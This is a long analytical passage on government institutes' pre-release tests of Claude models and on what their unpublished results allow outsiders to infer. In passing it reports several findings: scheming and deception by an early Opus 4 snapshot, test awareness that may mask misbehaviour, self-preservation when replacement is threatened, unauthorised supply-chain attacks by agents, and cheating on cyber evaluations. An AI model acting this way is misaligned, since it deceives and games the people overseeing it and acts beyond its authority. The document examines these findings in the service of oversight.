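However, these are only the cases that became public. If the institutes or a company had suppressed a much worse result, outsiders would see the same thing they see now. The silence about OpenAI's 2025 models makes suppression slightly less likely, because either both companies' models would have had unwelcome results or the silence would have a different reason in each case. There is no positive evidence of suppression, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the results.

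### For and against publishing

The British government defends private cooperation on practical grounds. In March 2026, as Parallel Parliament records, Narayan told Parliament that working closely with developers lets both sides share information and reduce risks, and that UK AISI's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities. On this view, tests are meant to get the model repaired. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it could help attackers. A company may also share less with testers who might criticise it in public, and neither institute can compel it to keep cooperating.

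This argument is strongest while a vulnerability is unfixed and weakens once the developer has fixed it. It doesn't justify permanently withholding a model's score on a public benchmark, for instance.

Some of the best arguments for publication come from UK AISI's own account of its purpose. In its post on early lessons, it wrote that outside evaluators can independently verify companies' claims and so support public confidence. But if the public learns only that a test took place, and learns it from the company, it has no independent finding to rely on and has to trust the company's description of the test.

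Budd (2026), a Republican US senator, argued for publication in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He accepted that the administration had to protect critical infrastructure and that the National Security Agency should have a part in testing. But he wrote that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the many groups, inside and outside government, that evaluate models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room for withholding dangerous details.

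In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Secretary of Commerce for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He was also worried by reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If those reports are right, by 2026 CAISI was disclosing less even about the models it had been explicitly told to cover.

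Budd and Khanna were arguing about the 2026 restrictions, so their arguments do not explain why no joint report appeared in 2025. Neither disputed that some findings should stay secret. The practical disagreement is over who decides what to leave out and whether officials must explain that decision.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

A joint report needs both institutes to take part and may also need the company's approval, so losing any one of these would be enough to prevent it. The lack of a joint report may therefore have a different cause from the lack of separate British and American reports.

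Two explanations have the most support. The first is the new US administration's priorities, which fit the end of joint reports on American models and the appearance of reports on Chinese ones. The second is UK AISI's habit of publishing selectively, often with pooled and anonymous results, which fits its practice both before and after its renaming. Together they could explain the missing joint report without any special decision about Claude, but no known document shows that they did.

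The next most plausible explanation is that a joint report needed the company's consent. This fits much of the same evidence, but outsiders have not seen the terms that would settle the matter. Security concerns are a less likely reason for the lack of a report, although they best explain why biological findings were withheld. Limited time and money probably made every publication harder, but little suggests they were decisive.

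The need to protect private tests is a weaker explanation still, because the institutes had already published scores without revealing the tasks. Suppression of unwelcome results ranks last because there is no direct evidence for it, though it is also the explanation that is hardest to disprove with the available evidence.

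## What outsiders can and cannot infer

Nobody outside the institutes, Anthropic and their governments knows why the results on the 2025 Claude models stayed private. People still draw conclusions from the tests and the lack of published results. These facts support a conclusion only if outsiders would have seen something different had it been false.

### That the institutes tested the models

This conclusion holds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the tests in public documents that named two government bodies, and either could have contradicted it if the tests had not happened. Neither did, and both later referred readers to Anthropic's account of their work on safeguards.

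The claim still rests almost entirely on the company's word. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, faced the same problem with all its evidence. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that the institute could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. That assumption is reasonable for whether a test took place, because a lie would be risky and easy to expose.

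Anthropic's sentence is weaker evidence of how extensive the testing was, since neither government would have had a reason to correct it if the tests had been light.

### That the testers found the models safe

Anthropic never claimed this, and the institutes do not certify models as safe. Even if the institutes had thought Opus 4 was dangerous, Anthropic could truthfully have published the same four sentences about their work.

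The institutes also treated pre-release tests as preliminary. In their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they planned more extensive evaluations after deployment, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed. They expected firmer conclusions from longer tests with more resources and from observing how a model behaves in realistic use.

### That they agreed with the choice of safety level

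Outsiders cannot tell whether the government institutes agreed with Anthropic's choice of ASL-2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best evidence that they did is Anthropic's statement that it "drew on" their analysis when it made the choice, but a company can draw on advice that it only partly accepts. The institutes may also have had no opinion, since the safety levels are Anthropic's own scheme and a tester can report how well a model does on a set of tasks without judging which tier of safeguards the company's policy then requires.

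For Opus 4, it is not obvious what a tester's agreement with Anthropic would mean. Anthropic had concluded only that it could not rule out that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. A tester could have supported the precaution whether they thought the model clearly crossed the threshold or probably fell short of it.

Anthropic's September 2025 post suggests that the institutes' feedback included doubts. Anthropic credited them with "pressure-testing our assumptions" and with identifying areas where its threat models, or accounts of how someone could use a system to cause harm, might need more evidence. This remark covers the whole collaboration, so it doesn't show that either institute questioned a particular decision.

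For a different review of Opus 4, outsiders can read the reviewer's opinion directly instead of inferring it from Anthropic's wording. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and METR (2025) published its review under its own name. However, the review came months after the release and concerned sabotage by the model, so it doesn't show the institutes' opinion on weapons.

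### That release shows they did not object

The releases are evidence against an objection from the institutes only to the extent that an objection would have made release less likely. The institutes could not stop Anthropic from releasing the models, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to follow their feedback. A warning of imminent catastrophe would surely have had some effect, so the releases make it unlikely that either institute gave one. They are much weaker evidence against ordinary disagreement, such as a complaint that Anthropic had tested too little or set a threshold too high.

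Opus 4 itself is an example of a release that followed an objection. Wiggers (2025), in *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Apollo Research had recommended against deploying an early version of the model because it tended to scheme and deceive. Apollo is a private research organisation, though readers could mistake the headline's "safety institute" for one of the government testers, which used to have that phrase in their names.

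Anthropic disclosed Apollo's finding in the Claude 4 card and explained why it released the model anyway. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a forum post, quotes the explanation. The early snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and Anthropic had not yet fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. The company had no results from the same tests on the final model, but it believed the problem was largely gone, based on its own similar scenarios.

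An outside tester objected to one version, and Anthropic still released another, so a release doesn't prove that nobody objected. Anthropic also published an outsider's unfavourable finding, so it did not hide everything unwelcome. But that finding came with the reassurance that it concerned a version nobody outside Anthropic would use. A finding that contradicted the final decision would have been harder to publish.

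### That Sonnet 4 was covered because Opus 4 was

Anthropic named only Opus 4 as a subject of the institutes' tests. Someone might argue that this hardly matters, because Anthropic described Opus 4 in the card as generally more capable than Sonnet 4, and if the stronger model passed, the weaker one must be safe too.

If the institutes found that Opus 4 fell well short of the ASL-4 threshold, then Sonnet 4, the weaker model, probably did too. But that finding would not show whether Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3, which was the open question. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so answering the question for Sonnet 4 required measuring how much weaker it was.

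The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also varied by subject. In Anthropic's tests, both models solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges and outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 solved five of nine tasks that involved breaking into a remote server, and Sonnet 4 solved three. In biology, where Deloitte examined both models, Anthropic did not treat one model's results as a substitute for the other's. But it left Sonnet 4 out of one cyber test, a set of simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 machines.

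The institutes may well have tested Sonnet 4. Readers just cannot get there from the fact that they tested Opus 4.

### That silence means bad results

This suspicion has some logic behind it. If institutes or companies tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones, a missing report is evidence of a bad result. The strength of that evidence depends on how often they publish good results, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate.

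Suppose that before any news there is a 5% chance that the institutes' results pointed to stricter safeguards than Anthropic chose, and that nobody would ever publish such results. Out of 1,000 tested models, 50 would then have results that contradict the developer's decision, all of them unpublished, and the other 950 would have favourable results.

If two in three favourable results become public, about 317 of the 950 stay private. Adding the 50 unfavourable results makes 367 silent cases, of which about 14% are unfavourable. If only one in ten favourable results becomes public, 855 stay private, and about 5.5% of the 905 silent cases are unfavourable. Silence therefore nearly triples the initial 5% probability of an unfavourable result in the first case, but barely changes it in the second.

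In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *r* is the share of favourable results that become public, the probability after silence is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)). The table gives illustrative values, including a higher starting probability for readers who are more suspicious of the company.

| Share of favourable results published | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.5% | 22% |
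| 1 in 3 | 7% | 27% |
| 2 in 3 | 14% | 43% |
| 9 in 10 | 34% | 71% |

So the answer depends on how often the institutes normally publish results, and the 2024 record is too short to establish that. Three tests of named models are known from that year: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the upgraded version and o1. The institutes published results for the last two. That is a rate of two in three, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. With a starting probability of 5%, the formula gives 5.5% at the low end of that interval and 86% at the high end.

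Even this assumes that the three cases are a fair sample, and there are good reasons to doubt that. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. If the two joint reports are compared with that total, the rate is below 7%, and silence raises the 5% only to about 5.3%. But the total includes models that were already public, and UK AISI might never have considered a joint report on many of them. The right comparison would be with tests like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, in the same months and under the same governments. If the institutes had stopped issuing joint reports on American models altogether, the silence about Claude would carry almost no information about Claude.

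The assumption that contrary results never come out is also too strong, because the institutes published their jailbreak findings in 2024. If they published half of all contrary results and two-thirds of favourable ones, silence would raise the 5% to only about 7%. If they published both kinds equally often, silence would not raise it at all.

On the other hand, contrary results might stay private even if nobody wanted to protect Anthropic. A government has most reason to keep a finding secret if it shows that a model gives real help with a weapon. Readers who disagree about motives could therefore still agree that silence makes danger somewhat more likely.

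How to interpret the silence also depends on the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was at ASL-2, a result pointing to ASL-3 would have contradicted Anthropic's decision. The same result for Opus 4 would have supported the decision, because the company had already adopted ASL-3. To contradict it, the institutes would have had to find that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 or that the new protections did not work well enough. There is therefore no reason to start by assuming that a contrary result was equally likely for both models.

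### Why good news might stay private

Economists have a stronger version of the argument from silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. They concluded that under certain conditions every seller except the worst will disclose the product's quality.

Five hypothetical companies have models that would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, where 5 is best. Each knows its own score and can publish it. If none of them publish, buyers assume the average, 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 then gain by publishing. Buyers now know that the silent companies have a 1, a 2 or a 3, and assume an average of 2, so the company with a 3 publishes as well. The assumed average falls to 1.5, and the company with a 2 publishes. Only the company with a 1 is still silent, so buyers can infer its score.

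Outsiders cannot safely infer that Claude's government test results were unfavourable just because Anthropic did not publish favourable ones. That inference requires a party that holds the results, benefits from good ones and is free to publish them without disadvantage to itself, and no party to these tests clearly fits that description.

The institutes hold the full results but have no commercial reason to publicize good ones, and UK ministers may prefer not to appear to endorse a company. Anthropic benefits from good results, but it may have received only a summary, as it does from the NNSA, and may not be free to quote it.

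Restrictions on what testers can publish are also common. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison sheet on later models, records that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could publish after a review by Anthropic and possible redactions. It also records that OpenAI's evaluators worked under non-disclosure agreements before the release of GPT-5 and needed approval to publish anything about that period. Testers may therefore need permission to publish even favorable results, though the sheet doesn't show that the government institutes were bound by the same terms, especially in early 2025.

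Publishing also has drawbacks, and even a small one stops the argument before it reaches its conclusion. If publishing lowers each of the five companies' scores by slightly more than one point, the company with a 3 no longer gains by publishing, since it would get a 2 by staying silent. Three of the five then stay silent, including that company, whose product is average. For a government test, the drawbacks include the staff time required, the risk of helping an attacker, and the exposure of methods that the testers want to use again. Publishing good results for one model also makes a company's silence about the next one look worse.

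Finally, the argument depends on a sceptical audience. The companies in the example publish because buyers think less of any company that doesn't. If most readers take "tested by the US and UK governments" as close to approval, a developer gets much of the benefit without publishing a score.

If the institutes had endorsed Anthropic's decision and allowed it to say so, Anthropic could have summarised their conclusions, as it did Deloitte's. It reported no endorsement, which is slight evidence that it had none it could use. But the institutes avoid endorsing models as a matter of policy, so outsiders should have expected no endorsement whatever the results were.

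### Chemical weapons: a judgement with no published test

The discussion so far has considered how much the institutes' unpublished results could add to Anthropic's own evidence, but Anthropic published no such evidence on chemical weapons.

Anthropic relied on the institutes' "chemical risk analysis", but no one has published such an analysis of these models or any other test result behind the chemical part of Anthropic's assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot check that part against test results. This does not mean that the institutes did the work badly or that the models were dangerous.

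CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably had the means to test Claude models for chemical risks. In May 2024, a year before the release of Opus 4, AISI published a post on tests of leading models that covered chemical capabilities. The Future of Life Institute lists chemical capabilities among the subjects that both institutes tested for GPT-5, released a few months after Opus 4. This makes it more plausible that "chemical risk analysis" included tests of particular Claude models, but work for OpenAI cannot establish what the institutes did for Anthropic. AISI's Trends Report pools its results, so readers could not tie a chemical finding in it to Claude.

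The stricter safeguards on Opus 4 only partly make up for the gap. Anthropic described them as having "a particular focus on biological risk mitigation". Anthropic also had some protections against chemical misuse, but did not explain in the card what they were or how well they worked.

By contrast, Anthropic published enough of its biological results for readers to dispute them, though it withheld some as too sensitive. For the weapons-planning trial of the Claude 4 models, it gave the size of each group, 8 to 10 participants, and a margin for each average: 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4.

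How certain the reported uplift is depends on the plus-or-minus figures, which Anthropic did not define in its account of the trial. If they are standard deviations among about nine people, the standard error of each average is around four points. The uplift from Opus 4 is then about 2.5 ± 0.5, which puts the limit of 2.8 within one standard error, so Anthropic was right not to rule out ASL-3. The uplift from Sonnet 4 is about 1.7 ± 0.3, more than three standard errors below the limit. If the figures are instead 95% margins, Sonnet 4 is only about two standard errors below it. The trial supports keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in both cases, but much more strongly if the figures are standard deviations.

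Some of the published biology results are awkward for Anthropic. For a test of virology questions with images, it set the threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Sonnet 4 exceeded this but stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic explained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the threshold, so it considered the test "saturated" and no longer informative. A critic may find that too convenient. In another test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Every model managed one or the other, but none managed both.

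Outsiders can do none of this for chemistry. They have no score to compare with a threshold, no sample size to question and no awkward result for Anthropic to explain. Readers who accept the chemical part of the assessment are trusting that the institutes' analysis was sound and that Anthropic interpreted it correctly.

### What critics and scorecards have concluded

No critic or defender appears to have published an analysis of the cards' passages on the two institutes. The closest published work is a series of scorecards and reviews that judge how companies test their models and report the results.

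In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment, the highest mark among seven companies. The model under review was Opus 4. The institute's expert panel praised the trial with human participants, but objected that no company had commissioned independent verification of its internal safety tests, so readers had to take the reported evidence on trust. The panel also said that outside tests for OpenAI and Anthropic gave only limited assurance, because the evaluators had to sign non-disclosure agreements. One panellist who gave Anthropic the top score still had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

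Anthropic gave or promised the institutes its capabilities reports, so someone outside the company may have checked its reasoning, which the objection about trust overlooks. But the objection still holds for the public, because neither institute has published an opinion on those reports.

Outsiders can't infer from a non-disclosure agreement that the testing was poor. Such an agreement limits what testers may tell the public, and therefore how much assurance outsiders can have, but it doesn't make the tests less thorough, and Anthropic could still learn a great deal from them. The panel was writing about evaluators in general and did not establish that the government institutes had signed such agreements.

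The C+ can't confirm Anthropic's account, because it measures how good Anthropic's testing looks if Anthropic's documents are accurate. The Future of Life Institute worked mainly from documents that companies had published, and Anthropic did not return the institute's survey.

A scorecard can lose a distinction that the system card preserves, such as the one between biological and chemical tests. The July index puts both in a single row, marks Anthropic "Yes" for Opus 4, and lists ten evaluations, all of them biological. A reader who looked only at the mark would conclude that Anthropic had published chemical tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a sheet from that November, records separately that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no internal or external evaluation of chemical risk. The two entries concern different models, so the difference between them is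 not evidence that Anthropic had stopped testing for chemical risk.

By 2026, OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* links OpenAI's lead to its wider set of evaluations and its participation in outside testing. It also notes that the grades are averages of expert opinion, not audit results. The ranking cannot be applied to 2025 because it covers later models, and a promise of future audits does not show what the institutes found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4.

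Reviews of documentation have the same limit. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares a 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) comes closest to addressing how useful government review is to outsiders. It examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their chemical and biological tests of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and considers these reports among the most detailed available. It argues that sharing details with safety institutes does not replace review by a wider pool of experts.

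The institutes can call on people with access to secret information about weapons, which a wider pool of reviewers would lack. That is a good reason to include government testers, but not to rely on them alone. Anthropic gave outside experts some biology results to examine, but for chemistry the institutes are the only reviewers it mentioned, and they have not published their conclusions.

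## What a card would have to disclose

Most of the facts that outsiders lack about the institutes' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 would fit in one paragraph. Readers of any claim that a government tested a model can look for nine things:

- Tester: a named institute can contradict a false claim, so the name is evidence that the test took place. "Government partners" is much weaker.
- Version: readers need this to judge whether the results apply to the model on sale.
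- Dates and length of access: an early test could have influenced the release decision. After a very short one, a low score is poor evidence of low ability.
- Safeguards on or off: with safeguards off, a score shows what the model can do. With them on, it shows what an ordinary user could get from it.
- Domains: a cyber test gives no assurance about chemical weapons.
- Tasks and scores: these allow comparison with the developer's own figures and with other models.
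- The testers' own conclusion: without it, nobody can infer that they agreed with the developer.
- Who approved the text: if the developer could veto criticism, a lack of criticism means little.
- What the testers withheld, and why: this separates a risk they examined in secret from one they never examined.

A developer could supply the first five in two or three sentences without revealing a single result.

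The table below applies the list to the institutes' November 2024 report, the two 2025 cards and two later disclosures. The later disclosures are a passage by UK AISI in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published itself in April 2026.

| | Joint report, Nov. 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Claude 4 card | Sonnet 4.5 card | UK AISI on Mythos Preview |
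|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Both institutes, test by test | Both institutes | Both institutes | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| Version | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | A pre-release snapshot | Not stated |
| Access | "Limited" | Not stated | Not stated | From 22 September | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Tested, but status unclear in capability tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
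| Domains | Biology, cyber, AI development, safeguards | CBRN, cyber, autonomy | CBRN, cyber, autonomy | Misalignment | Cyber |
| Tasks and scores | Detailed | None | None | Comparative rates, tasks outlined | Scores, run counts, token limits |
| Testers' conclusion | Yes, with a disclaimer | No | No | Yes, preliminary | Yes |
| Text | By the institutes | By Anthropic | By Anthropic | By UK AISI, printed by Anthropic | By UK AISI |
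| Withheld results | British biology findings, no reason given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The length of access and the state of the safeguards are the most neglected items, although neither would help an attacker.

### The Claude cards after May 2025

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the company "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" because the model was only an incremental improvement on Opus 4. It also states that the outside assessments of Opus 4 were still relevant to the new model's capabilities and risks.

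Anthropic supported the first part of this argument with scores. For example, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4. But readers cannot check how far the older government tests apply to the new model, because they have never seen the results of those tests.

The statement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September 2025 post on the institutes' pre-deployment tests of its classifiers, which mentions Opus 4.1. Both could be true if "evaluations" in the addendum meant only capability tests. But someone who read only the addendum would have concluded that no government had tested anything connected with Opus 4.1 before its release.

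The Sonnet 4.5 card is the first to include findings by a government institute. Anthropic gave late pre-release snapshots to UK AISI and Apollo Research, and both sent summaries "on fairly short notice" for it to publish. UK AISI got access on 22 September and Anthropic published the card the same month, so the institute had at most eight days.

It studied misalignment, including what the model does when it discovers that another model will replace it. In these simulated situations, the snapshot remarked unprompted 16.6% of the time that it was in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

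The card reports two other findings that can be compared with this one. Apollo found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases for the snapshot and 22% for Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's own automated audit, the model refused or objected along these lines in about 13% of transcripts. The rates differ because the scenarios and measures differed, but both outside testers found a marked increase over Opus 4.1. Apollo wrote that it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, and Anthropic published that caveat alongside its own more confident view.

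UK AISI's second finding was favourable. The snapshot acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1, as judged by an automated grader. The institute warned that the rates were useful only for comparing models, not for predicting behaviour in normal use. It built the tests partly on Anthropic's tools and scenarios, so the results are less independent of the company's methods than results from tests written from scratch.

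UK AISI's text describes the model, in square brackets, as "an early snapshot", while Anthropic called it a late one. The brackets at least show where someone changed the wording. Anthropic wrote that it had found no significant differences between this snapshot and the released model on the behaviours the testers studied. It gave no such assurance about the institutes' tests in either of the earlier 2025 cards.

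The institutes' results on misalignment began to appear with the Sonnet 4.5 card, but the card contains less about chemical weapons than its predecessors. Its section on chemical risks no longer mentions the institutes' "chemical risk analysis". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic still says that it relied on partners for chemical assessments, but does not name them there.

In a later card, most likely the one for Opus 4.5, Anthropic includes the heading "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" among the tests of biological risk. The heading alone identifies the tester, the method and the safety level at issue, whereas the passage on Opus 4 gave no method or level.

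In 2026 Anthropic moved the section on outside testing towards the front of its cards. The table of contents in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided not to make generally available, lists "External testing" under the introduction. So does the one for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

By September 2026, METR was the outside tester named in the summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that METR's testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment" of the model's ability to automate AI research. Anthropic was still paraphrasing, but it reported that the findings agreed with a particular conclusion, which it never claimed for the government institutes in the two cards of early 2025. It used similar words about Opus 5.5 in its public summaries of October 2026. In the sections of those summaries on the Responsible Scaling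 Policy, Anthropic attributed no findings about Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 to a government institute.

The summary for Haiku 5.5 does mention the institutes, because UK AISI and CAISI helped a security company, Gray Swan, create a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The summary does not attribute these scores to the institutes, but a hurried reader could mistake them for a government finding because the institutes helped create the test.

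UK AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted that model to selected American organisations. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulations with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An outside tester with early access could have checked that improvement. If every card had a short entry for each institute in the same format, even when the entry was only "did not test", readers would notice such a change without a press report.

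### UK AISI's reports on named models

UK AISI's Trends Report gave pooled results, but its report on Mythos Preview four months later named the model, described the tests and gave scores. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

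The institute also published the number of attempts and the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Readers can use the number of attempts to work out how uncertain the result is. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level.

UK AISI also disclosed the limits of the simulation, which had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. AISI cautioned that this failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

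The April report's charts include both of the earlier models that Anthropic said the institutes had tested. Claude Opus 4 is in a chart of non-expert and apprentice-level cyber tasks, with results averaged over ten runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is in the chart for "The Last Ones", also with ten runs and with a limit of 10 million tokens. The text does not discuss either result, so readers have to estimate the scores from the charts.

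These are the closest thing to British capability scores for the two models, though they are probably not the missing pre-deployment results. UK AISI did not date the runs, but in April 2026 it described its paper on the network simulation as recent, so it probably tested 3.7 Sonnet on that simulation long after the model's release. The Opus 4 runs could be older. Either way, UK AISI evidently saw no lasting security reason to withhold every cyber result for these models.

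UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, shows why the version matters. It describes the April work as pre-deployment testing and reports results for a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

The improvement from three successes to six may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of progress. Both versions had the same name, so readers of a card that said only "Mythos Preview was tested" would not have known which results applied.

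UK AISI's May post also estimated the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the estimate was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI disclosed that it had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and that just six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure that model's limit. AISI added that results under the token limit understated what recent models could do.

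Later reports covered models from several companies. UK AISI's *Blog* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 published in the spring. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people depend on) more often than the company's earlier models. On 23 October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the institute's testing.

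That incident led UK AISI to publish findings embarrassing to itself and two companies. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents based on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions. The disclosure includes the exact dates of the runs, which the 2025 cards lacked.

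A card would also have to disclose how the testers checked the scores. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success rate that includes cheating could overstate a model's skill, even if the testers counted the successes correctly.

UK AISI's 2026 reports supply much of what Anthropic's passages on the institutes lacked, but almost entirely for cyber attacks and model misbehaviour. None of the posts listed for 2026 is devoted to how much a named Claude model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

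### What CAISI has published

CAISI has published nothing comparable on a named American model, as far as its public lists show. NIST's list of AI news includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, both Chinese models, but no evaluation devoted to an American one. The institute's page under its newest name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Yet according to the same page, the institute is supposed to assess both American and adversaries' systems.

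In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI reported the Chinese model's results individually. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. For comparison, they reported that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" had reached 28.5 steps on average, but they did not name those models in the text.

The table leaves open whether Mythos Preview was tested with its safeguards on or off. In the assessment, CAISI and UK AISI disclosed this for the closed American models in two sentences. They had switched off system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. A reader should therefore not treat the American scores as a measure of what an ordinary customer could do.

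CAISI has gained access to more American models without publishing proportionally more about them. When it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, its director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it scale its work "in the public interest", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### What rules and standards ask for

Anthropic published both 2025 cards before the main rules and standards on this kind of reporting existed. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

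SB 53 requires less disclosure about outsiders' tests than about the developer's own. A developer must describe how far outsiders were involved, but the wording does not clearly oblige it to publish what they found. Anthropic could argue that its four sentences on Opus 4 would have met that requirement. The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may redact material for reasons such as public safety, national security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

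The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, goes further on outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and to including any available reports by those evaluators in a file for the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A tester's findings could therefore reach the AI Office without appearing in the system card.

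STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, what the tasks look like, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of human experts. STREAM has no legal force, but it comes closest to the "tasks and scores" item on the checklist.

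Britain still relies on voluntary testing. In August 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan defended that system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek. A legal right to test would settle whether UK AISI gets access, but readers of system cards would also need a separate rule on what the institute must disclose.

### Publishing without helping attackers

Several options between a full report and silence would give attackers little help. The simplest is to publish scores on public benchmarks. Attackers can already read the tasks, so a score gives them little beyond a ranking of models. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI and UK AISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. They reported that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.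 The same approach would have worked for Opus 4 on Cybench in May 2025.

A model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark in training, and few public tasks come close to the weapons questions that governments care about most. Publishing overall success rates on private tasks, as UK AISI did in its April report, could partly address these problems. Readers learned that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, but they did not get usable instructions for the attack.

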